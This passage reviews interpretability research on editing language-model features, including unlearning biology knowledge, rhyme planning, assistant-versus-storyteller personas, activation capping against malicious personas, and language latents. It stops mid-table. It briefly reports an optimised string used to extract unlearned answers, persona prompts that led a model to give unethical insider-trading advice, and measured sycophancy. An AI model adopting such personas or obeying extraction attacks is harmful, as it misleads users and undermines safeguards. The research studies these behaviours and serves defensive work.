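Perhaps the biology latent only detects tokens about biology, and any large vector added at those tokens would disrupt the answer. To test this, whenever a biology latent was active, Farrell and colleagues clamped a randomly chosen latent instead.

In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the real ones. In gemma-2-2b-it, a later version, random directions lowered accuracy on the biology questions much less than the real ones did, and they harmed the prediction of ordinary text more. The bat question, the example that looks most like a meaningful exchange, comes from gemma-2b-it, the model that failed the control. But the control measured overall accuracy using sets of latents, so it doesn't settle what happened on that one question.

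Farrell and colleagues tried clamping other latents that were active on the bat question. Some changed nothing, and others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only the biology latents changed the answer with few side effects. At the strengths that changed the answer, clamping latent 9163 barely affected how well the model predicted web text. Clamping it to values as low as −30 did not lower scores on unrelated questions.

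This is weaker evidence against damage than it seems. Latent 9163 responds to a narrow range of topics, so clamping it would have few side effects on history questions, whatever it did to the bat question. Testing for damage requires measuring the activation on the bat prompt itself, for instance with Liu and Chen's downstream test, which holds later neurons within their natural range.

### What later unlearning work changed

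Across many questions, the early method harmed unrelated abilities about as much as RMU did, or more. Two 2025 papers describe attempts to fix this by changing when the edit applies.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, look at the whole prompt first. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, computes the share of tokens on which at least one selected biology latent is active:

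$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens with a selected latent active}}{\text{all tokens in the prompt}}$$

The method intervenes only if this share is higher than in 95 per cent of ordinary encyclopaedia passages, so an isolated mention of mutation in a history question no longer triggers it.

When the method intervenes, it sets every selected latent to a large negative value at every token, including tokens where the latent was at zero. This is closer to negative steering than to the clamping that Farrell and colleagues used, and further from removing a feature. On questions that gemma-2-2b-it had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer choices, accuracy fell to 29.64 per cent, compared with 50.00 per cent for RMU and 59.22 per cent for the earlier SAE method. Scores on unrelated questions stayed above 99 per cent of their original level.

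Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried two variants on the base model Gemma-2-2B. The first, Clamp Prime, raises the activation level that triggers the clamp slightly above zero, because they found that few latents are ever exactly zero. It cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 58.6 to 29.9 per cent. The second, Refusal Clamp, uses biology latents only as a trigger. When one is active, it sets to −500 a different latent that an automatic labeller had associated with refusal. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell to 27.2 per cent, close to chance, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 57.1 to 53.5 per cent.

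Refusal Clamp resembles the control with random directions, since the vector it adds has no obvious connection with biology. If the refusal label is right, a large negative value should make the model less inclined to refuse. Yet this variant removed more correct answers than clamping the biology latents did. When Khoriaty and colleagues then tried to extract answers by adding an optimised string to the prompt, the model produced gibberish. These results are easier to explain as damage to the model than as one piece of knowledge replacing another.

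Both papers' main results measure accuracy, which is reasonable when the goal is to stop a model from giving dangerous answers, but they don't show which wrong option replaced the right one. An accuracy of 27 per cent could come from a uniform distribution over four options, from a fixed letter, or from a confident second choice that changes from question to question. The 62 per cent figure for RMU is a rare exception in this line of work, though it concerns letters rather than the content of the answers.

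### A rhyme with two candidates

The rhyme is better evidence of a runner-up, because the researchers could see the second candidate inside the model before they removed the first. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

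The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to test whether the model looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. This is a relative of the SAE whose features reproduce what the model's MLPs compute and can each write to several later layers. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second.

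Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features. According to *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model now ended the line much more often with other rhymes, such as "habit". The words before the rhyme also changed. The comparison with a starving animal disappeared, and one version read "His hunger was a powerful habit".

We would expect this result if a runner-up had replaced the original answer. "Habit" was already a candidate in the unedited run, so nothing new was needed to replace "rabbit". The result does not show rerouting, because the model no longer produced "rabbit".

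However, whether the behaviour survived the edit depends on how it is described. If it is "ending on a word that rhymes with *grab it*", it survived. The "habit" features might have stayed at the same strength, which would be redundancy, or become stronger once "rabbit" was removed, which would be rerouting. We could distinguish the two only by comparing the activations of the "habit" features with and without the edit.

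In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected a feature for a chosen word, rather than suppressing one, and the model ended its line on that word in 70 per cent of cases. This shows that such a feature is often sufficient to produce a rhyme word, but the success rate doesn't measure how often a suppressed word is replaced by one that was already active.

In another test, the experimenters suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit", injected a feature for "green", and repeated the edit at each token position. The edit affected the last word only when made at the newline. This is good evidence that the newline mattered on this prompt, but the experimenters chose the replacement themselves and had suppressed the obvious runner-up, "habit", along with "rabbit".

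Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features, or the model does not always choose its rhyme in advance. All of these results come from one model, and outsiders cannot inspect its weights or transcoder.

### The same test in open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines in one rhyme family, such as "-ing", subtracted this average from that of another family, such as "-ight", and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this steering changed the ending "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

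Steering at the last word of the first line worked across the models, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In both cases the vector contains the new rhyme family, so a successful switch can't show which rhyme the model would have produced if the old family had simply been removed.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated the combined suppression and injection on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, whose third line ends in "about", he suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected one for "around". Doing this at the final token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme, raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. It had no effect at any other position. He first presented this as a replication of the Anthropic result, but corrected the claim in July 2026 because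 the position that worked was not the newline.

The replacement word had a starting probability of one in 20 million, so no realistic number of samples from the unedited model would have produced it at that position. The injection created this replacement rather than promoting a runner-up. Jacopin's follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, shows that the suppression was not really suppression either. He checked the features at the position where the edit worked, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and found that all of them were inactive there. Clamping an inactive feature to a negative value removes nothing and instead adds the reverse of the feature's direction.

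The follow-up also had the models write a whole line, with the edit made at the newline before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." These features promote a word as the next token, so an edit at the newline affects that token and then fades.

Jacopin then ran a test without the transcoder. He copied the whole residual stream at the newline, at every layer, from one poem to another that differed only in the last word of the third line. With the edit, 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the donor poem's rhyme family, compared with 4 without it, a difference that chance could explain. He estimated that the test would have detected a rate of 1.4 per cent. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for this version, so the result covers one small model.

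These small models can use attention to read the rhyme at any time from the last word of the third line, which the copying left in place. Maar and colleagues suggest that this access weakens steering at the newline. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that attend to both the last word of the first line and the newline while the model writes the second line. Putting only those two heads into their steered state recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets.

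*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar late lookup in Qwen3 models. Near the end of the second line, the models use attention to retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Without this intervention, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

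When Hanna and Ameisen kept the words the model had written under steering but switched the steering off before the last word, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases, so the changed words still allowed the old ending. They also did little to prepare for the new rhyme, since the steered model was no more likely to reach it from those words than from the original ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, adjusted the middle of its line to suit "habit".

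Size probably accounts for part of this difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict the coming rhyme from the activations. The advantage of the newline over the first word of the next line grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter version. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so this is weaker evidence than a successful edit, but it agrees with the steering results.

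Most of these experiments inject a replacement, so they are weak evidence about what removal alone does. Hanna and Ameisen also ran a test that only removes features. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to produce "an" before "accountant", and features for the coming noun are already active by then. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right article when it was "an", but had almost no effect when it was "a".

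The likely reason is that "a" is the default. It is the more common article in English, and the smallest Qwen3 models chose it every time. If the features for "accountant" raise "an" above "a", removing them is enough to make the model choose "a", without a negative clamp or an injected alternative. Hanna and Ameisen report the probability of the correct article but not the gain for "a", so the switch to "a" is an inference, though a fairly safe one with two articles to choose from.

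## Suppressing story-telling features brings back the assistant

Chat models default to being a helpful assistant, a much larger default than choosing "a" over "an". Danilov and colleagues found that this assistant can reappear when a user has asked for fiction. When they suppressed certain features that make Gemma's writing more vivid, the model wrote plainer stories and also introduced them or commented on them, as an assistant would.

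### Finding and testing the features

Danilov and colleagues collected 42,500 short outputs from Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google chat model with 4 billion parameters and 34 layers. The model answered as itself in 7,500 of them and wrote a story in 5,000. In the other 30,000, it played a character named in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The characters were a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. The prompts covered 25 emotions because the researchers expected emotional exchanges to bring out the differences between speakers.

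They then looked for SAE latents at layers 9, 17 and 22 that were active on the words "you" and "I" or on the tokens between the user's turn and the model's. They discarded latents that were rarely active, equally active in every setting, or sensitive to the exact wording of the request. They steered each remaining latent up and down at every token, by twice its peak activation. They used twelve test prompts, four for each setting, and sampled each prompt three times in each direction, which gave 72 outputs per latent. Each of the six combinations of setting and direction had 12 outputs, and they kept a latent only if at least 10 of the 12 showed its effect in at least two combinations. This left 108 latents at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

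Another language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared the steered outputs with unsteered ones and described the effect of each latent. A human annotator checked 191 outputs and confirmed 90 per cent of the effects the model had marked. The model had caught 98 per cent of the effects the annotator found. A second annotator agreed with the first on 93 per cent of outputs.

However, the annotators saw the judge's description and decided only whether an output matched it, so the check doesn't show whether another description would have fitted better. This matters because the researchers instructed the judge to find one effect per latent and suggested that the two directions usually push that effect opposite ways. But they also read the outputs themselves before assigning the final labels.

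### An assistant in place of a storyteller

The researchers labelled 92 latents as narrative, meaning that they make text more vivid and literary whatever its subject. They labelled another 15 as assistant-inducing. Suppressing a latent from one group sometimes produced the behaviour of the other:

| Layer | Narrative latents | Suppression brings out the assistant | Assistant-inducing latents | Suppression brings out narrative writing |
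|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 17 | 35 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 22 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 92 | 11 | 15 | 4 |

For 81 of the 92 narrative latents (about 88 per cent), suppression did not bring back the assistant. The assistant returned most often at layer 9, where the most layers remain to respond to the edit.

Latents 4360 and 133 at layer 9 illustrate the effect. One test prompt was a request for a short story about the last robot on an abandoned space station. With latent 4360 suppressed, the model began "Okay, here's a short story" and then told a fairly atmospheric one. With latent 133 suppressed, it began the same way but continued in short, flat sentences and kept repeating the title. Another prompt was a request to play Lyra, an elven archivist. Without steering, Lyra adjusted her spectacles and smoothed her velvet robe before speaking. With latent 133 suppressed, the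 reply was "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here."

Neither change is complete, since Lyra keeps her name and her job. Danilov and colleagues describe the result as an assistant attempting to portray a character instead of writing as that character. The request for fiction clearly survived in these examples, even though the edit applied to every token, including the instructions. This counts against the explanation that the edit erased the request and left the model to answer as usual.

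In normal use, both latents are mostly off when the model answers as itself. Latent 4360 was active in 7.7 per cent of those replies, but in over 90 per cent of replies for every character and in all the requested stories. It is active mainly at the newline just before the reply. It was active in only 20.5 per cent of cases where the model continued a story without being told to write one, so it seems to help start the fiction. Latent 133 stays on through stretches of a character's speech. It was active in 4.3 per cent of the assistant's replies, in all the stories, and in at least 97.5 per cent of replies for three characters, but in only 45 per cent for the English teacher, whose manner is closest to the assistant's.

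Danilov and colleagues call the state associated with these latents Immersive Simulation Mode. They don't claim that either latent is necessary or sufficient for it. The mode occasionally appears without a request for fiction, most often when the user is stressed or angry. It also appeared when a user playfully asked a "wise digital oracle" to settle a quarrel over a shared drive, and the model replied with stage directions about its digital spectacles. Suppressing latent 133 restored the model's ordinary manner.

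### Measuring the shift inside the model

Since these judgements depend on reading text, Danilov and colleagues also measured how steering moved the activations. They ran 40 neutral prompts twice, once with no system prompt ($A$, for assistant) and once with one of the four characters ($R$, for role-play). The difference between the average activations at layer $\ell$ gives a direction from the assistant towards the characters:

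$$d_\ell = \mathrm{mean}_p\, h^{R}_\ell(p) - \mathrm{mean}_p\, h^{A}_\ell(p)$$

On separate prompts that assigned a character, they steered each latent up and down and measured the difference between the two runs along this direction. This steering was much weaker, at one quarter and one half of the layer's average peak activation.

A latent can create a gap simply because its own direction overlaps with $d_\ell$. To allow for this, the researchers steered 40 random latents, fitted a straight line that predicts the gap from the overlap, and counted only the excess:

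$$z = \frac{\text{gap} - \text{predicted gap}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the random latents around the line. At its strongest layer, each of the 11 narrative latents had a $z$ between 1.0 and 3.7. Steering these latents up moved the model towards the characters, and steering them down moved it towards the assistant. One of the layer-9 latents had the opposite effect until layer 21.

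A $z$ of 1.0 is weak evidence. If the random latents follow a bell curve, about one in six would do at least as well, and picking the strongest layer makes a high value more likely by chance. A $z$ above 3 is much harder to explain that way. The researchers also report p-values below one in a million in most layers, but these show that the gap is consistent across the 40 prompts, not that it is unusually large compared with those of random latents.

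Of the four latents in the reverse group, two moved the model towards the assistant, as expected, and one had an effect that varied erratically with strength. The fourth moved the model towards the characters, possibly because its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with one of the 11 narrative latents.

A check on Llama-3.1-8B, with independently trained SAEs, found a latent with an even cleaner pattern. It was never active in the assistant's single replies and was active in at least 99.8 per cent of the role-play and requested-story samples. When it was suppressed, Lyra called herself "an expert in information management, classification, and retrieval", which is professional language rather than the language of a fantasy library. This is evidence that a second model has such a feature, but it doesn't show how many narrative latents behave this way.

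The models also entered the immersive state at different speeds. In simulated ten-turn conversations with an emotional user, Gemma's latent was strongly active from the first turn, while Llama's started at zero and reached its usual role-play level by the fourth.

### Why the researchers did not ablate

Danilov and colleagues steered latents instead of ablating them because other latents or other tokens can sustain a behaviour after one latent is removed. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to, so they concluded that ablation understates a latent's role.

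The same check supports the simpler conclusion that no single latent was necessary. The researchers give no figures for it, and they did not ablate all 11 narrative latents together, which would have helped to distinguish a shared role from a negligible one. They found that suppressing latents 4360 and 133 together had the strongest effect. We would expect this if the two had a shared role, but the researchers again used negative steering rather than ablation.

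### Does strong suppression add something new?

Subtracting twice a latent's peak activation might add assistant behaviour rather than remove story-telling. The activation rates support this objection. Latent 4360 is active on only 1 to 3 per cent of tokens and latent 133 on 21 to 43 per cent, so on most tokens there is nothing to remove.

Strong steering alone isn't enough to bring out the assistant. Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, at matched strengths. Of these 150 directions, 86 had a consistent effect, but none brought out the assistant.

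The roughly 420 SAE latents that were neither narrative nor assistant-inducing provide a stricter control. Suppressing them at twice their peak never brought out the assistant as the main effect. The assistant could still have appeared as a side effect for some of them, since the judge had to choose one effect per latent.

The return of the assistant therefore has something to do with narrative latents in particular, but it could still come from reversing their directions rather than from their absence. In the simplest version of this idea, the edit writes "assistant" directly into the activation. The gentler steering is slight evidence against that version, because the shift was larger than the overlap predicted, which suggests that later layers probably added to it. But this test measured activations rather than text, and it also pushed inactive latents below zero.

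The intervention may also have damaged the model, especially in the case of the story that kept repeating its title. Danilov and colleagues used a single strength for the text experiments because using several would have made the outputs much harder to judge. Gradually lowering the strength would show where the assistant first appears, and setting all 11 latents to zero would show whether removing them is enough to bring it back. Since ablating single latents did so little, the better guess for now is that reversing the directions produces most of the effect.

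### Steering away from the assistant

If the assistant and the storyteller are opposites, pushing a model towards the storyteller should turn the assistant into a character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried this on three larger models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, averaged its activations for each role, and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role at one end of this direction, compared with 27 to 50 per cent on the next nine.

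For their steering experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average assistant activation $a$ minus the average role activation $\bar r$. Starting from the assistant and moving a distance $k$ away along the axis gives

$$a - k(a - \bar r) = (1-k)\,a + k\,\bar r$$

At $k = 1$ the activation reaches the average role. Above $k = 1$ it overshoots and may no longer correspond to any character the model normally plays.

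The outputs changed in a similar way. The researchers used 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models normally accept while still calling themselves an AI. Qwen was given the role of a debugger and, when pushed slightly away from the assistant, claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When pushed further, it claimed to "pray to the god of the code". Qwen mostly invented human identities and Gemma mostly nonhuman ones, while Llama did both about equally. When pushed furthest, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

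The text in these results resembles the literary writing that Gemma-3's narrative latents promote, and it shows that suppressing the assistant doesn't lead to neutral text either. But the theatrical style comes partly from the method, because moving away from the assistant adds the average of hundreds of roles, including bards, ghosts and prophets.

Lu and colleagues also tested a gentler edit towards the assistant, which they call activation capping. With $v$ as the axis and $\tau$ as a threshold, it replaces the activation $h$ by

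$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

When the component along the axis is below $\tau$, the edit raises it to $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of ordinary outputs, which is close to the assistant's average. Editing 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious persona by nearly 60 per cent, without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. Qwen still accepted the role of a broker of insider information, but it refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. So restoring the assistant's behaviour doesn't require extreme values, at least when the edit acts on the whole axis rather than on one latent.

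### Lower arousal, more refusals

A change of emotional tone can also bring out a typical assistant behaviour. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for matching directions in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 211,225 emotion-labelled texts to compute a vector for each of 27 emotions, then fitted two directions that best recovered the model's own ratings of how pleasant and how exciting each emotion is.

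Subtracting the arousal direction made the model refuse more often. On two sets of requests that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless, the refusal rate rose from 20 to 86 per cent and from 8 to 86 per cent. Subtracting it at a somewhat lower strength reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, from 78 to 61 per cent on questions about politics. Raising arousal had the opposite effects, while random directions changed the refusal rate by no more than 3 percentage points. Valence had less consistent effects.

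An established refusal direction, which other researchers derived by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, is almost at right angles to the plane of valence and arousal, so the refusals were not simply built into the edit. The hedging and rationalising directions discussed earlier, by contrast, were nearly opposite.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect works through individual words. Refusals usually begin with words such as "I can't", and answers that comply often begin with "Here" or "Yes". Steering could make one of these openings more likely, and the rest of the reply would follow from it. On harmful requests, a refusal word was the most likely first token for 91 per cent of prompts, and raising arousal lowered this to 68 per cent. The refusal rate fell by a similar amount, from 86.5 to 59.5 per cent.

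There are two problems with this explanation. First, refusal words differ from compliance words about three times as much in valence as in arousal in the model's output weights, yet arousal gives cleaner control. Second, an experiment froze the scores of 21 such words at their unsteered values. Without steering, this should have changed nothing, but refusals fell from 86.5 to 26.0 per cent. The procedure must therefore have altered the output in some other way, so it is hard to use as evidence that the words cause the refusals.

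When Gemma is writing a story, suppressing a narrative latent may do little more than make "Okay" a likely first word, which a sentence introducing the story would naturally follow. This is worth testing by supplying the first sentence of a story and only then starting the suppression, to see whether the assistant still interrupts.

The arousal effect also appears in two Qwen3 models, but it is smaller and needs much stronger steering. Ordinary text can have a similar effect. When Sun and colleagues put sentences such as "Your friend Bob is dead" before a request, Llama's activations moved towards lower valence and arousal, and the model refused up to 30 percentage points more often.

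### A default or one end of an axis?

The assistant could be a model's default, one end of an axis, or both. If it is a default, it should appear whenever the influences that make the model write as someone else become too weak. If it is one end of an axis, it should appear when something pushes the model toward that end, and a push the other way should produce an identifiable opposite.

The axis does seem to have an opposite end. Steering away from the assistant produces theatrical characters even when the prompt asks for a lawyer, and there would be no reason to expect this if the assistant were simply a default. The axis also seems to exist before assistant training. Lu and colleagues took it from chat models and applied it to the corresponding base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Steering towards the assistant end made the base models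 describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often in spiritual or religious terms. Assistant training may therefore have placed the model near one end of an existing range of characters.

The case for the assistant being a default is stronger in role-play than in stories. When Gemma plays a character, many of the assistant's features stay active. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 per cent of replies for every character, including a dog. Suppressing the immersive features could therefore expose assistant features that were already active, which would make the assistant a runner-up.

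That feature was never active in stories, and the assistant-inducing latents at layers 17 and 22 were almost entirely inactive. But layer-9 latent 17452 was active in every requested story and in none of the other settings, and turning it up makes the model describe how a story should be written instead of writing it. So commenting on the story may already have been a candidate behaviour before suppression, even though the assistant's usual traits were absent. Otherwise, suppressing a narrative latent would have to switch the assistant on. A simple test would be to count how many of the 5,000 unsteered stories already open with a phrase like "Okay, here's a short story".

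Lu and colleagues describe a case in which a model seemed to return to its default without any edit. Qwen had been playing the insider-trading broker and readily giving unethical advice. After several requests for practical explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time. The researchers call this an "Assistant attractor". But the model may have been responding to new questions suited to an assistant, with no separate pull towards a resting state. Across their simulated conversations, the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in a model's position on the axis.

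The assistant is also less distinct from other roles in languages with little training data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured the length of the vector that separates the assistant from very different roles, which averaged 17.47 in languages with plenty of training data and 8.85 in those with little. If the separation depends on the amount of training data, suppressing a narrative feature might bring the assistant back less reliably in a language with little data. However, this comparison measured only the vectors, not the effect of any edit.

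## Suppressing French

Language is a stronger case for control by a single feature than story-telling, which ablating one latent rarely changed, or the assistant, which was already Gemma's default behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that suppressing one French latent in Gemma 3 suppressed its production of French but not its ability to understand the language. The model's performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed intact. The paper calls the intervention shallow because it changes what the model tends to output without removing its knowledge.

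The model needed that latent to produce French if setting it to zero was enough to stop the French, but not if the edit required a large negative value, as it did with the biology latent. The paper uses "ablating" and "suppressing" for the same edit, so the wording doesn't show which value was used.

French comprehension is the more informative of the two checks. MMLU is in English, so a French latent should be mostly inactive on it, like the biology latent on history questions. The latent is active on the French text in a comprehension test, so if the model still understands that text, the edit probably hasn't done much general damage.

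### Finding the latents for a language

Translations make language latents fairly easy to find, because the same sentence in two languages differs in little except the language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used 100 sentences in ten languages. They scored each latent $s$ for each language $L$ by

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

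where $\mu_s^L$ is the latent's average activation on text in that language and $\gamma_s^L$ is the average across the other nine. In most languages, one latent scored far above the rest. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

These latents respond to context as well as individual words. Deng and colleagues wrote sentences that ended in a noun from another language. A French noun activated the Spanish latent more, and the French latent less, after a Spanish opening than on its own. The same happened with Korean nouns, though less strongly, and both effects grew in deeper layers. So the latents seem to track which language the text is in at that point, which is information needed to predict the next word.

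To test what the latents do, Deng and colleagues projected out the top two latents for a language, one layer at a time, and measured the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions. The loss rose much more on text in the target language than on text in the other languages, and the size of the increase varied a lot between layers.

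Deng and colleagues describe this as a loss of ability in one language. But the loss can rise without any loss of ability. If a word exists only in French, its probability splits into two parts:

$$-\ln p(\text{word}) = -\ln p(\text{French}) - \ln p(\text{word} \mid \text{French})$$

The first part depends on the probability the model gives to French continuing, and the second on how well it predicts the right word among French words. Suppose a model gives French a probability of 0.9 and, within French, gives the right word 0.5, so its loss on that word is 0.80. If an edit lowers the probability of French to 0.1 but leaves the probabilities within French unchanged, the loss rises to 3.00. A rise in loss is therefore equally consistent with a change in the choice of language and a loss of knowledge, and the intact comprehension in Gemma 3 favours the first explanation.

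### Removing two French latents together

In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, projecting out the top two French latents together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from projecting out each one alone. Deng and colleagues call this synergy. It suggests the latents are redundant, meaning either can keep the model in French when the other is missing.

A small invented model shows why. The probability of French is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each of two French latents adds 4 to $z$, and the rest of the model adds −3, which favours another language.

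| French latents left | $z$ | Probability of French | Loss from the choice of language | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | – |
| One | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| Neither | −3 | 4.7% | 3.049 | 3.042 |

Removing each latent separately produces increases that add up to about 0.61, but removing both together produces an increase about five times as large. When only one is removed, the other still keeps French ahead, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. The model does not reroute, because the remaining latent contributes 4 both before and after the edit.

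If removing two latents together raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, the excess is only a hint of redundancy, because the loss curve gets steeper as French becomes less likely. Suppose each latent adds 1 to French's logit lead over its rival and the rest of the model contributes −1. Removing one latent would raise the loss by 0.38, and removing both would raise it by 1.00, which is more than the sum of 0.76. Yet one latent would only be enough to bring French level with its rival. The size of the excess matters, and so does whether the model still writes French after a single removal. Later layers could also produce an excess by making up for the loss of one latent but not of two.

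General damage is a less likely explanation for the excess, because the same joint edit raised the loss on Spanish and Japanese by roughly the sum of the single effects in every layer. The Japanese result is weak evidence, since those effects were nearly zero, but the loss on Spanish rose considerably in some layers. In six of those layers, the second French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents, so the edit removed one Spanish latent and left the other in place. If the excess comes from removing both latents that support a language, Spanish shouldn't show it.

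Editing one latent is enough to suppress French in Gemma 3, even though French has two supports in Gemma 2. The differences between the models and their dictionaries may fully explain this, but the type of edit could also account for it. In the invented model, forcing one latent's contribution from 4 to −4 lowers $z$ to −3, the same value as removing both latents. Strongly suppressing one latent can therefore cancel the other's support, so a successful edit of this kind doesn't show that French depended on a single latent.

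### The English exception

In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) repeated the projection test on Llama-3.1-8B but chose the latents differently. They kept the latents that were active in every one of 100 sentences in one language. They then discarded any that were also active in every one of 100 sequences of random tokens, reasoning that such latents respond to something more general, such as punctuation. This usually left fewer than five latents per language.

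Projecting out the top two latents raised the loss substantially for the target language and hardly at all for others, with larger effects in later layers. Deng and colleagues had already included this model and used SAEs from the same collection, so the result mainly shows that the finding doesn't depend on how researchers select the latents.

By contrast, removing the top two latents for English barely changed the loss in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in a model trained mostly on English text. On this account, English is spread across many latents, unlike German or Portuguese, so removing a few has little effect.

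A more mundane possibility is that projecting out the top English latent removed very little, since its average activation was close to zero even on English text. The selection method may also have excluded better candidates. Random tokens from the vocabulary of an English-centred model include many pieces of English words, so a latent that responds to English words would be active on the random sequences and fail the filter.

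Another possibility is that the model writes English by default and so needs a signal for French but not for English. This would explain why the top English latent is so weak. It would also mean that removing the French signal should make the model write English, which the entanglement account does not predict.

### Switching a language on

Adding a language latent has a clearer effect than removing one. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, compared 1,000 English sentences with their translations into each of four languages: French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They then gave Gemma 2 an English prompt and shifted one latent, at one layer, by the average difference between the two languages:

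$$a_j' = a_j + \Delta_j$$

In the best cases, 90 per cent of the continuations were in the intended language, and they largely kept the meaning. Gemma 2 9B continued the prompt "Artificial intelligence is important because" with "c'est le futur" and went on in fluent French. Middle and late layers worked best.

The shift is about as large as the difference that ordinary French text produces, so the objection about extreme values applies less to this result than to the edits at twice a latent's peak. The result shows that one latent can be sufficient for French, at least on some prompts and at a well-chosen layer, but not that the latent is necessary.

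Other latents control whether the model translates at all. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies one latent in Gemma 2 and one in Gemma 3 that help to start a translation. Ablating them lowered scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, in every setting for Gemma 2 and in all but one for Gemma 3. The settings included prompts and language pairs without any English. The latents are therefore useful whatever the target language, which suggests that the models represent "translate this" separately from "write French". A lower score could mean a worse translation, a translation into the wrong language or no translation, and each would be a different replacement behaviour.

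### Where the model settles on a language

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, traced where the choice of language takes effect in the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They gave the model translation prompts with five worked examples, ending in the name of the target language and a colon. They paired sentences that the model translated badly in one direction with the same sentences in another direction that it handled well.

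They then copied the residual stream at the final colon from the successful prompt into the failing one. Each edit changed one layer, and only while the model generated its first token. To separate language from content, they compared four kinds of donor: the same sentence, a different sentence, an average over all successful prompts, and the average difference between successful and failing prompts, which they added to the existing activation. If a different sentence works equally well, the effect can't come from the sentence's content.

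In six comparisons, the successful prompt asked for English and the failing one asked for another language. Copying did almost nothing before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, all four donors began to switch the output to English. With the same sentence as donor, the edit raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation, scored out of 100, by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. With a different sentence, the gains were 7.8 and 28.5 points. At layer 17, the same sentence gave a larger gain than a different one, 36.1 points against 31.8, because the model now received the sentence's content as well. Between 68 and 94 per cent of the outputs were in English.

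Most other target languages took effect later and less reliably, at layers 22 to 24. Copying a request for Chinese into a prompt for Khmer switched 44 per cent of the outputs at best. For Ukrainian to Russian, the figure was only 8 per cent. Two other models showed the same order:

| Model | Layers | English takes effect | Content takes effect | Closely related target languages separate |
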